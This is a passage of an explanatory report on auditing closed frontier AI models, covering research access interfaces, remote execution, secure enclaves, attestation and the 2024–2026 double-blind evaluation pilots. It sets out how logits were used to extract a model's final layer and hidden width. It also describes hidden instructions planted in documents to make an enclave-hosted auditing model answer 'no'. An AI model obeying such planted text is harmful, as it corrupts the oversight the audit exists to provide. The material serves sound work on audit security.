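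In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) asked what researchers would need from such an interface. They reviewed 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers. Only six of the papers relied entirely on an API. In 32, the researchers studied models that they or their employers had built, and in 22 they used open models. None of the 25 papers on interpretability (the study of how models work inside) relied on an API alone. Seven interviewees, all academics, said that access often determined which projects they could take on.

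Researchers also lacked basic facts about the models they did use. One assumed that a company had trained its model on human feedback and published explanations of the model's behaviour on that basis, then learned from several credible sources that the company hadn't.

Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a "research API" with these features:

- information about the model's size and training, and about which model is answering;
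- logits, and a choice of how the program picks tokens from them;
- old versions that stay available after new ones come out, so that others can repeat the work;
- fine-tuning;
- families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size.

The most trusted researchers would get access to the most sensitive functions, and a board independent of the company's own research could decide who qualified. The interviewees disagreed about whether interpretability research could work this way. One thought researchers could map what happens where in a model without seeing the numbers, but another objected that even such a map would reveal the sizes of the model's parts.

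No common research interface has followed. OpenAI's researcher access programme subsidises use of its API but doesn't provide deeper access to its models. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) urged developers to set up structured programmes and policymakers to create one with an independent mediator. Developers have instead made separate arrangements with each auditor, such as the filter-free and helpful-only versions described earlier. According to RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, which summarises a meeting of about 40 experts, these arrangements depend largely on the companies, and there is no agreed working definition of access. The forum post *Model access for third-parties* warns that the gap between what a developer's employees and outsiders can do with a model may widen.

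### Sending code to the data

OpenMined's software library PySyft implements remote execution. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe its use by the Christchurch Call, a group of more than 120 governments, online companies and civil society organisations formed to combat extremist content online after the 2019 terrorist shootings in Christchurch, New Zealand. In 2023 the group ran a pilot with the French video site Dailymotion. It had similar projects with Twitter and LinkedIn, but Beers and Toner give details only for Dailymotion.

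Dailymotion uses an AI algorithm to recommend videos. The company uploaded a private dataset to a secure server, listing each video's ID, title, tags and a measure of how strongly the algorithm had recommended it. It gave the outside researchers mock data so they could write and test their program without seeing real records. The researchers proposed to examine whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos, and submitted their code with an explanation of exactly what it would do. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the code run on the real data. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

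Beers and Toner report that the arrangement avoided extensive legal review because the researchers never saw the private data. That is an advantage over the usual alternatives, which they describe as long legal agreements, visits to a secure site, or tight limits on the questions. But they don't say how long approval took, so it's hard to tell whether the method would suit an auditor who has a week before a model's release.

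The pilot was also easier than most audits of a frontier model. The researchers studied a table of past recommendations that Dailymotion had prepared, and never ran the algorithm themselves. If the company had left out unfavorable records, the procedure as described would not have revealed the omission. Beers and Toner acknowledge this problem and suggest that later versions could detect owners who delete a model's logs before an audit.

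The same set-up could work for a chatbot. An auditor who wanted to know how often it gives toxic replies could write a program to score stored conversations, test it on mock ones, and ask the developer to run it on the real logs. The program might return a single percentage. The developer would need to read the code carefully, because code meant to return an average can reveal a private record if it averages only one. The auditor may also miss oddities in the real data, because mock data can have the right columns without containing anything that would prompt the auditor to look for them.

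### Experiments on models hosted elsewhere

Interpretability research needs a more elaborate system, because the researcher has to read or change activations while the model is running. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) describe one they built in *NNsight and NDIF*. NNsight is a programming tool that researchers install on their own computers. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which the US National Science Foundation supports, hosts large models and runs the experiments.

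In one example, a researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B the phrase "The truth is the" and wants to know what happens if three neurons in one layer are strongly active. The researcher writes a few lines of Python that set those neurons to 10. NNsight first converts the code into an "intervention graph", a description of which activations to read, which to overwrite, and what to calculate from them. It sends the graph to NDIF, which adds these steps to the model's ordinary computation and returns only the values the researcher marked for saving. In this case, activating the neurons reverses the meaning of the model's answer, for instance from "truth" to "lie".

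NDIF runs most of the computation on the server and can return only a final score. Petals, an earlier system, sends activations to the researcher's computer for editing and then back again, which takes much longer. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues designed NDIF this way for speed, but the design would also suit a developer that wanted to keep its activations private. They found that for models with three billion or more parameters (roughly, weights), using NDIF was faster than loading the model onto one's own computer.

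NDIF, however, was built to make research on open-weight models cheaper, and it gives no access to closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude. Users work with a copy of the parameters so that one person's experiment doesn't spoil another's, but NDIF doesn't have to stop them from taking the weights, since model providers have already released those. A developer that adopted the system for a closed model would have to restrict what users could save, a problem that a later section takes up. It would also have to reveal some of the model's architecture, as the pessimistic interviewee had predicted, because NNsight needs an outline of the model on the user's computer before it can send a request.

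Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that companies could adopt their design while keeping their models' parameters secret. No company had shown this with a closed model when they wrote, but Anthropic had already built a similar internal system, Garçon, which lets its staff inspect and modify models on a remote cluster. Garçon runs whatever code a researcher writes, so each user needs a separate copy of the model for safety, which is expensive.

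### How logits gave away a layer

Bucknall and Trager included logits in their recommended features in October 2023. Five months later, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that an outsider could use logits to extract part of a closed model.

The attack depends on the last step of the model's computation. By then the model has reduced the text to a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is its hidden width. It multiplies them by a table of weights, *W*, to get one logit for each of the *l* tokens in its vocabulary:

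*z* = *W* · *g*(*p*)

Here *p* is the prompt and *g*(*p*) is the list of *h* numbers. The vocabulary size *l* is much larger than the width *h*. In the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA, for example, *l* is 32,000 and *h* is 4,096.

In a toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens, each prompt produces five logits, but the model calculates all five from two numbers, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>. If *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> are the two columns of *W*, every list of logits has the form *x*<sub>1</sub>*w*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>*w*<sub>2</sub>. Once two prompts have produced independent lists, every further list is a mixture of those two. An attacker who notices this can infer that the width is 2.

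The same thing happens in a large model. The attacker collects logits for *n* prompts and puts them side by side in a table *Q*. Since *Q* = *W* · *H*, where *H* contains the hidden numbers for all the prompts, *Q* can't have more than *h* independent columns, however large *n* becomes. Rounding errors make these columns hard to count directly, so the attacker uses singular value decomposition, which finds the independent directions in the data and measures the size of each. The sizes drop sharply after about *h* directions. For the open model Pythia 1.4B, the drop came at 2,047, close to the true width of 2,048. The decomposition also gives the attacker *W* · *G*, the final layer multiplied by an unknown *h*-by-*h* table *G*.

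Commercial APIs didn't provide complete lists of logits, but OpenAI's provided enough to reconstruct them. It returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and it let users add a "logit bias" to make chosen tokens more or less likely. The attacker could add a large bias *B* to some obscure token *i*, which pushed it into the top five alongside the usual favourite, *R*. If the API then reported log-probabilities *y<sub>i</sub>* and *y<sub>R</sub>*, the difference between the original logits was

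*z<sub>i</sub>* − *z<sub>R</sub>* = *y<sub>i</sub>* − *y<sub>R</sub>* − *B*

The attacker could cover the whole vocabulary by repeating this with four new tokens at a time. Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on five of OpenAI's models with the company's permission, and OpenAI confirmed that they had found the exact width of each.

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the final layer |
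|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers' blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), says they warned the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its API after the usual 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted requests that combined a logit bias with log-probabilities, which made the attack much more expensive but still possible. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so it wasn't vulnerable.

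The attackers got a small part of the model. In the smallest LLaMA, the final layer contains about 131 million numbers, or 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for this layer and no obvious way to reach the one beneath, because the operations there aren't simple multiplications. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) goes slightly further, showing that the pattern of hidden numbers can reveal a narrow point in the layer below, which is still far from recovering that layer's weights.

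### Do tighter interfaces help?

Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that by the summer of 2026, most commercial providers had removed the logit bias and showed only the log-probability of the token the model chose. They found that even this reveals something about a model's architecture. Their method, NightVision, feeds a model strange prompts made of symbols such as emoji and Braille, so that almost any token might come next. It repeats each prompt until the same large set of tokens has appeared for every prompt, then analyses the log-probabilities much as Carlini and colleagues did. It also measures how long the model takes to start answering, which helps estimate its number of layers and total size.

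On 32 open models, NightVision's estimates of width were off by 23% on average, and exactly right for four. Given an accurate width, its estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53% for models with more than three billion parameters. It needed over 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters. At $1 per million tokens, that rough estimate would cost over $200,000, while the 2024 attack got an exact width for $800 or less. The restrictions therefore seem to have worked fairly well.

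They do much less to stop a rival from imitating the model's abilities. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, tried to copy the mathematical reasoning of a model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Training a new model on only the top logits recovered 12% of the target ability, training on all the logits recovered 56%, and training on text generated by the original model recovered 96%. This is one experiment on one kind of task, but it suggests that a developer that already sells its model's answers adds little to the risk of imitation by also showing an auditor the logits.

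The architectural leak matters more when the auditor receives full logits. The model produces a list of logits for every token it writes, so an auditor could calculate the width of the smallest LLaMA from a few thousand words of ordinary test answers. The developer could prevent this by returning logits for fewer tokens than the model's width, which would still be plenty for most tests. It could also add random noise, though this would make the logits less accurate. Bucknall and colleagues think a contract could deal with most of the risk, and suggest that software might detect the systematic requests used in an extraction attack.

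Logits can also reveal information about the input. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), researchers used a model's top logits to guess details of the input that the question hadn't asked about, and did better than chance even with only the top 20. A company that lets outsiders run code on its users' private data should therefore be careful about approving a program that returns logits.

### What the auditor has to take on trust

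Both methods do a good deal to protect the developer but little to protect the auditor. The developer can read any question sent through its interface, and with remote execution it also reads the auditor's code and learns exactly what is being measured. Bucknall and colleagues point out that OpenMined's original proposal for auditing models required the owner to see and approve all of this code. OpenMined was working on ways to keep the code private, and has run its software inside secure enclaves to hide the test questions.

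The owner can also refuse a research question, and Beers and Toner note that in every deployment so far, the company could reject any of them. Dailymotion agreed to a question that might have embarrassed it, but a company that expects a bad answer has less reason to agree. Shevlane anticipated the complaint that structured access leaves developers with too much power, and replied that governments could require them to provide a minimum level of access.

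Finally, the auditor has to trust the developer about which model is answering. The leak in the logits is useful here. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), which reports the same weakness that Carlini and colleagues found, points out that each model's outputs have their own mathematical pattern, which customers could use to notice when a provider had changed the model. The paper argues that this benefit outweighs the harm and that providers don't need to alter their APIs. Providers restricted them anyway, which also made this check harder.

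*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) develops a stricter version of the check. Most models scale their last activations to a standard length, which places them on a sphere. The final layer then stretches the sphere into a many-dimensional ellipse whose shape differs for each model. Someone who knows a model's ellipse can tell whether the full set of log-probabilities for a single token came from that model. In tests on four open models, this method identified the right one every time. It could also distinguish the finished Olmo 2 from a version saved shortly before the end of training.

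An outsider would find it practically impossible to fake this signature for a large model, because working out the ellipse would take far too many requests and too much computing. But the developer already knows the ellipse and could calculate log-probabilities to fit it. An auditor could therefore use the signature to catch a developer that quietly switched models, but only if the developer hadn't faked it. The auditor would also need to know the shape of the ellipse, which comes from the final layer's secret weights, or rely on a third party that knew it.

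Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving a neutral intermediary a full view of the evaluation, so that it could tell each side what that side needed to know. This would require no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control over the audit.

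## How to run an audit inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave can do the job of a neutral intermediary. The developer sends in the model, the auditor sends in the questions, a program runs the test, and only the result comes out. Neither side has to trust the other to keep a secret, but both have to trust the chip and the program. Checking the program takes most of the effort.

Chipmakers built enclaves for customers who rent computers from cloud companies, not for audits. The operator of a rented machine can normally read everything in its memory. The operator could also run a different program from the one the customer asked for and send back invented results. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the Gemini test described at the start, treats these as two problems, and the chip has a separate mechanism for each.

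### How the chip protects data

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages and a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer also publishes certificates for the public keys, so an outsider can tell a genuine chip from an imitation.

The chip encrypts an enclave's memory with a new key, which it creates each time the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. Someone who removed the memory modules would find only encrypted data. Software inside the enclave also encrypts whatever it writes to disk, using keys that exist only in the protected memory. Gloria Z (2026) notes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that the operator can still see the pattern of memory accesses from outside. A later section describes attacks that exploit such leaks.

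Older enclaves, such as Intel's SGX, protected one specially written application in a small amount of memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine (a software imitation of a computer, with its own operating system), so they can run ordinary programs.

Large language models also need graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate chips with their own memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes two ways to bring a GPU inside the protected area. Some GPUs, such as Nvidia's H100, have their own enclave features and can exchange encrypted data with the main processor. Otherwise, engineers can attach an ordinary GPU so that only the enclave can use it, but data then crosses the connection unencrypted. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) points out that even the H100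 lacks a main processor's means of keeping memory confidential, so operators have to isolate the GPU in other ways and switch it off and on again to clear its memory.

### How an outsider learns what is running

An outsider identifies the enclave's software by its hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash.

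An enclave loads its software in layers: firmware first, then the core of the operating system, then the programs that run on it. Each layer hashes the next before handing over control, and the chip folds every hash into a running record, *R*:

*R*<sub>new</sub> = Hash(*R*<sub>old</sub> ‖ Hash(next layer))

The symbol ‖ means that the two values are joined end to end. Because each value of *R* depends on all the earlier ones, a change to any layer changes the final value, which engineers call the measurement.

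The chip then signs the measurement, and this signed statement is the attestation. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write it as

σ = Sign<sub>*sk*</sub>(Hash(*code*), *nonce*)

where *sk* is the chip's secret signing key and the nonce is a random number that the outsider has just chosen. Without a nonce, an operator could start the approved software on Monday, save the signed report, and show it to the auditor on Tuesday while running something else. The outsider uses the public key, *pk*, to check that

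Verify<sub>*pk*</sub>(σ, Hash(*code*), *nonce*) = 1

The outsider also needs a way to send secrets to this enclave and nowhere else. Otherwise an operator could forward a genuine report from a genuine enclave but supply its own address for the data. To prevent this, the enclave creates another pair of keys when it starts and includes the public one in the report. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), which sets out a way to run safety tests in enclaves, the developer checks the report, then uses the enclave's public key to produce an encryption key *k* and a sealed version of it, *c*. The developer encrypts the model with *k* and sends it with *c*. Only the enclave holds the private key that can recover *k*.

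### What a hash stands for

A valid attestation shows the auditor that the enclave loaded software with a particular hash, but not what that software does. If someone publishes the source code, the auditor can read it, but still has to confirm that it produces software with that hash.

A reproducible build links the source code to the hash. Engineers specify the exact tools, libraries and settings, so that anyone who builds the program from its source code gets the same file, bit for bit, and therefore the same hash. Auditors can rebuild the program themselves or ask someone they trust to do it. Trask and colleagues point out that a single honest person can expose a substitution by rebuilding the program and publishing the mismatch.

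Many programs aren't fully reproducible, and Gloria Z says engineers often rely instead on a trusted build service, such as GitHub Actions, to certify the result. As other fallbacks, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source code, or using a program that a third party has already built and checked. They warn against letting either side control the build alone, since a developer that built the enclave software could add a function that reveals the auditor's questions.

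The lowest layers, such as the processor's microcode, are closed, so auditors have to trust AMD or Intel for those. Trask and colleagues think this adds little risk. The same manufacturer already vouches for the attestation, and every customer gets the same low-level code, so an operator can't use it to target one auditor.

A matching hash can be falsely reassuring if the measurement leaves something out. Gloria Z cites a review of WhatsApp's private AI system by the security firm Trail of Bits, which found that such omissions were a major source of weaknesses. For example, an operator might change what a program does through a setting that the chip never measured. If the software allows remote logins, someone could also alter it after the chip has measured it. Operating systems for enclaves therefore don't support remote login, keyboards or screens.

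Published code also needs competent reviewers. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) reports that volunteer reviewers had missed flaws in published code. Miller also traces recent breaches at services selling private AI to a server left in developer mode and to flawed software inside an enclave.

### Two users who don't trust each other

The enclave described so far protects one user from the machine's operator. An audit has two users, the developer and the auditor, who also need protection from each other. The hardware alone can't provide this. If the developer supplied a program that answered the auditor's questions and then sent those questions to the developer, the enclave would still run it and produce a valid attestation.

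The classic version of the two-user problem is the cryptographer Andrew Yao's "millionaires' problem". Alice and Bob want to know who is richer, but neither wants to reveal a bank balance. They can agree on a short program that takes one number from each of them, outputs whose is larger, deletes both numbers and shuts down. One of them starts an enclave running the program. Both read the source code and check that the attestation matches it before sending their encrypted numbers.

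If the program didn't shut down and let Bob submit new numbers, he could try the middle of the possible range, see whether Alice had more, and keep halving what remained. If Alice has less than $1 billion, 30 comparisons would reveal her balance to the dollar. The program also can't check whether either of them entered a true number. An audit has both weaknesses, because repeated tests can gradually expose a secret and a developer can load a different model from the one it sells.

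This solution would work for an audit if all the secrets were data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend such a design, in which the enclave runs a generic, public program that can load any model. Anyone can inspect that program, so it must not contain secrets. The weights and architecture arrive later, encrypted.

Trask and colleagues expect real audits to be more complicated, because the developer has to supply the code that runs the model and the auditor often supplies code to ask the questions and score the answers. Either program may contain trade secrets, which the other side would see if it read all the code. Without that check, either program could copy the other side's data out of the enclave.

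### Hiding code without letting it send data out

The solution depends on how programmers build software. A large function calls smaller ones, which call smaller ones still, down to elementary operations such as adding two tables of numbers. Public libraries such as PyTorch and JAX provide these operations, so they are not secret. The developer wants to hide which ones it uses and how it combines them.

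The developer can black out part of its code, as long as the hidden part calls only functions on an agreed list (an "allow-list"). The list excludes every function that can send data over a network or write it somewhere it would leave the enclave. For example, hidden code could call PyTorch's addition function as often as it needs to, but could never call a function that opens a network connection. OpenMined's tool syft-restrict checks the hidden code and attests that it calls only functions on the list. The auditor then reads the rest of the code normally.

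The auditor can hide code in the same way, but this is riskier for the developer because the auditor's program produces the result, which leaves the enclave. If that program could read the weights, it could copy some of them into what looked like a column of scores, using only arithmetic. Trask and colleagues say that the auditor's list must also exclude functions that could leak the developer's property, but they don't explain how to recognise one. A sensible precaution is to give the scoring code only the model's answers and to leave the code's last few lines readable, so that the developer can see exactly what it outputs.

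Allow-listing also doesn't stop a developer from rigging the audit. Using only functions on the list, the hidden code could detect safety questions and make the model answer them more cautiously, so the auditor would need separate evidence that customers get the same code. The method also takes a lot of engineering when a developer's code relies on custom functions, and in the Gemini pilot AVERI agreed to go ahead although some of Google's code remained uninspected.

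### The seven steps

Trask and colleagues turn this into a procedure that uses PySyft, the remote-execution software from the previous section. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, PySyft coordinates how the two sides submit, approve and run their confidential code.

1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model, while the auditor gathers the questions and the scoring code. They confirm that they want to work together. This is the time to settle which version of the model the auditor will test and what each side wants to hide, since both affect the code they have to write.

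2. One side starts the enclave, usually on a cloud service, and pays for it. That side gains one special power, which is to switch the enclave off. A developer that saw a test going on longer than expected might be tempted to use it, so the auditor should preferably start the enclave, or the two should agree to report any interrupted run. They should also consider who operates the cloud. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe running the Gemini test on Google Cloud, so the developer's own company operated the machine.

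3. Each side asks the enclave for an attestation, with its own fresh nonce. It checks the manufacturer's signature, the nonce, and the measurement of every layer against the values it expects. It should also reject firmware versions with known flaws. Neither side should accept the other's word that the checks passed, and neither should upload anything secret if a single value differs.

4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each side can upload a mock version of its model or test for the other to practise on. They can skip this if they both use a standard interface. The developer should look carefully at what the mock reveals, because random weights arranged in the real model's layout would give away its architecture. The auditor's mock questions shouldn't resemble the real ones.

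5. Each side uploads its code, with any redactions, and its private assets. PySyft runs nothing until both have approved. In this order the weights and questions enter the enclave before anyone has reviewed the code that will use them, so their safety depends on the base software from step 3. A cautious party could upload its assets in encrypted form and hold back the key until step 6 is over.

6. Each side receives the other's redacted code, along with the statement from syft-restrict that the hidden parts stay within the allow-list. It reads the visible parts, checks where every output goes, and approves the code or refuses. The auditor should make sure that no error message or log carries the questions back to the developer. The developer should confirm that the result has the agreed form and that the auditor can't run the test again with small changes.

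7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to one side or to both, as they chose when they submitted it. An overall score tells the developer little about the questions, but the model's individual answers might reveal a great deal, since a refusal often repeats what the user asked for. When only the auditor receives the answers, the developer can't check the grading, and the two may want to agree on how to handle a dispute. The enclave then shuts down, which destroys its memory key.

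### Leaving a record for people who weren't there

A regulator or customer may later want to check that the two sides did all this properly. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a signed record for a related problem, in which a public agency uses a secret AI model to help score research grants and applicants want proof that it used the approved one. The enclave signs a bundle containing the attestation, the output, a timestamp, and hashes of the inputs and outputs. The hashes let someone confirm later that a file is the same one, without the record revealing its contents.

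The same kind of record would suit a model audit:

| Item in the record | What someone can check later |
|---|---|
| Attestation, with the manufacturer's certificates | A genuine enclave produced the record |
| Measurement of the software | The enclave loaded the approved version |
| Hash of the weights | The developer tested the same model that it shows to a later inspector |
| Hash of the questions | The auditor hasn't swapped the questions since |
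| Signed and timestamped result | Nobody has altered the result |

To make the second check, a reader needs to know which version the two sides approved. Bicakci proposes that the agency publish a signed list of approved hashes in advance, in a log that exposes later changes. An agency that kept its own list would have a conflict of interest, so he prefers that an independent party keep it. In a model audit, that party would be someone other than the developer.

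The record covers only one enclave. As Gloria Z explains, the same machine can run a second enclave with a different model, and the first one's attestation won't show it. Even if the record is correct, the score is worthless if the auditor asked poor questions.

### A language model as the auditor

Some audit questions don't involve running the developer's model. Suppose a developer's rules require staff to alert a safety committee before they continue a training run that shows signs of cheating, and the auditor wants to know whether they followed this rule. The evidence is in thousands of internal messages full of other secrets. An ordinary program can't judge what the messages mean, and the developer doesn't want an outsider to read them.

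A language model inside the enclave could read them instead. Shumailov and colleagues explain the idea with the millionaires' problem again. Alice and Bob agree on a public model, such as Google's Gemma, and on a prompt that asks which of two numbers is bigger. They also agree to allow only 32-bit whole numbers as inputs and only "first" or "second" as outputs. The system must keep the model from remembering anything between runs, control where information can flow, and let both sides verify that the agreed model, prompt and limits are in place. Cryptography already solves this toy case with stronger guarantees. Shumailov and colleagues want to use models for tasks that nobody can write down as a formula.

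For the training-run audit, the two sides would agree on the model, the exact question, the set of messages and the permitted answers, perhaps "yes", "no" and "unclear". A simple filter outside the model would block anything else. Each answer carries at most log<sub>2</sub> 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of information, so 50 questions could reveal no more than about 80 bits, or ten characters of ordinary text, which is too little to copy out the messages. But if one of the questions is whether the developer uses a particular training method, a "yes" could reveal a valuable secret. The developer therefore has to review the questions, which also lets it refuse awkward ones. A later section discusses how far the law should allow this.

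Longer answers would be more useful to the auditor but much riskier for the developer. Duddu and He found that running a model in an enclave isn't enough to protect private inputs, because the model can repeat them in its answers. They trained a model to resist quoting sensitive details and added a monitor to rewrite answers that paraphrase them. In their tests, leakage became negligible, and the model's performance on other tasks fell by less than six percentage points. This is encouraging, but their test data came with labels showing which details were sensitive, and a developer would struggle to label every trade secret in its staff's messages.

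The auditor's biggest worry is that the developer writes the documents, so an employee could insert a hidden instruction telling the model to answer "no". Bicakci considers the same trick in grant applications, where an applicant might hide instructions in white text on a white background, invisible characters, or a file's metadata. His system removes anything a human reader wouldn't see and records suspicious material for an auditor to examine later. He accepts that new tricks will get past it. A developer could also mislead the model with ordinary visible sentences, which no such filter would remove.

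The choice of model makes this harder. Shumailov and colleagues note that full attestation in practice requires an open model, since both sides need to know what they are approving. But the developer can download an open model and practise on it until it finds wording that fools it. A closed model would prevent this, but at least one side would have to trust a model it couldn't inspect. Using several models from different companies and releasing only the majority's answer would make the system harder to fool, though a developer could practise on all of them if they were open.

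Mistakes are also hard to correct, because no human auditor sees the messages. If the model wrongly reports a violation, the developer might clear itself by submitting another document or agreeing to a more precise question. The auditor would have to limit these appeals, or the developer could keep rephrasing its evidence until the model changed its answer. A missed violation is worse, because the developer has no reason to appeal and the auditor has no way to notice. In Bicakci's system, a human panel reads the original applications and makes the final decision, but an audit meant to keep the documents secret can't include that safeguard.

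The enclave also cannot detect missing documents. Bicakci's grant system hashes each application when it arrives, which would expose any change made before the model read it. But grant applicants want the agency to read everything they submit. A developer with something to hide would leave out the worst messages, and the enclave would produce a valid attestation for the rest. To catch this, someone would have to examine the company's systems and confirm that the enclave was receiving all the relevant records.

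## What the enclave pilots tested and what they left untested

Between 2024 and 2026, three groups tested audits in secure enclaves. OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI, since renamed the AI Security Institute) rehearsed the procedure with public data. Researchers at the University of Cambridge measured how much an enclave slowed down a public model. Only Google and its partners ran a pilot with real secrets from both sides of the audit, and they used one of Google's cheaper models.

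### A rehearsal with public data

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the 2024 rehearsal in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Engineers already knew a good deal about enclaves, but not whether two organisations with their own ideas about what to keep secret could agree on a program and run it together. GPT-2, a small model OpenAI released publicly in 2019, stood in for Anthropic's closed models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for AISI's confidential test questions.

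Each organisation ran its own PySyft server. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU. The procedure resembled the seven steps in the previous section. A researcher from either side could propose a test after studying mock versions of the model and the data, and staff on both sides had to approve its code before it ran.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. The transfer and computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4% of the total. People spent the rest writing the code together, checking it and approving it. Trask and colleagues also planned to judge the trial by how long each organisation needed to get internal permission to take part, but they give no figure. Getting permission may well have taken longer than the call.

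Half an hour is not long for a single test, but auditors often revise a test after seeing the first answers. An auditor who changed the code 40 times would need about 18 hours of joint calls at that rate. The two sides could save most of this time by approving one program that accepts new questions, up to an agreed number.

The rehearsal also let the outside researcher see the model's whole architecture, which was a serious gap in the developer's protection. That didn't matter for GPT-2, but few developers would accept it for a closed model. Participants complained that the software showed too much technical detail and said they would prefer something like the padlock a web browser displays for a secure connection. Trask and colleagues warned that larger tests would need clusters of GPUs, and that the timing of messages between them could reveal something about the model.

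OpenMined later wrote that the rehearsal had missed the main milestone, which was for two organisations to protect assets that were actually confidential.

### The price of an enclave without a GPU

*Attestable Audits* describes the Cambridge prototype, which involved no secrets and no second organisation. Its main value is the detailed measurements the researchers published. They used AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology, which required them to run the model on an ordinary processor instead of a GPU. They chose this limited platform so that the design would also work on better hardware.

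The researchers tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. To fit it into the enclave's memory, they stored each weight in 4 bits, which makes a model slightly less accurate. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three public tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising, and toxic conversation. Then they ran the same tests on three machines without an enclave.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on the knowledge test |
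|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores (same hourly price as the enclave) | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, Nvidia L40S GPU, 16-bit weights | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave was about 110 times slower than the GPU, so 100,000 tokens would take 15 hours instead of a little over eight minutes. The researchers report that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU, but their prices ($5.80 for the enclave and $0.12 for the GPU) give a ratio of about 48. The lower figure matches the ratio for the four-core machine without an enclave, so they may have compared the wrong pair.

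Both ratios make enclaves look worse than they are, because most of the difference comes from the missing GPU. On the same number of cores, the enclave was only 10% slower than an unprotected machine. It cost 2.2 times as much mainly because the researchers had to rent a machine with eight cores and leave half of them outside the enclave. They estimate that a version with a suitable GPU would cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU use.

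The compression is a more awkward problem for an audit, because an auditor testing the compressed model might miss a dangerous ability that the full model has. The compressed model scored 7.5 percentage points lower on the knowledge test than the 16-bit one, though some of that gap could be chance, since the compressed model's three runs differed by up to four points. Rates of toxic answers were much closer, at 2.4% in the enclave and 2.6% on the GPU. The design lets an enclave do the compressing and sign the hashes of both versions, which proves that the small model came from the large one but not that they behave alike.

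*Attestable Audits* also proposes a way for customers to check that they are using the model the auditor tested. The developer would run the model in an enclave, which would compare the model's hash with the published audit record and would not start if they differed. Each answer would come with a signed statement linking it to the audited model and its score. The developer would have to run its whole service in enclaves, though, which is a much bigger commitment than running one test there.

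The paper also suggests that the parties could repeat an audit on enclaves from several manufacturers. A reader who distrusted Amazon could then rely on Intel's signature. But every enclave would hold the weights and the questions, so one broken enclave would be enough to leak them.

### Real secrets on both sides

Google's trial, in the summer of 2026, consisted of two separate tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI took its prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, and their writers had worked under strict non-disclosure terms. They included requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and violent crime, and also covered hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

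Both sides followed the seven-step procedure. The enclave was a virtual machine on Google Cloud with an Intel processor and one H100 GPU. The trial let auditors keep their test questions secret without receiving an unencrypted copy of the model's weights. Trask and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no outside auditor had ever received such a copy of a frontier model's weights for that purpose.

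Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates the model's preview version to 17 June 2025, more than a year before Google announced the trial on 27 August 2026. Customers had been using the model for most of that time, so Google wasn't exposing an unreleased product. The model's weights were still secret, though, which separates this trial from the earlier two.

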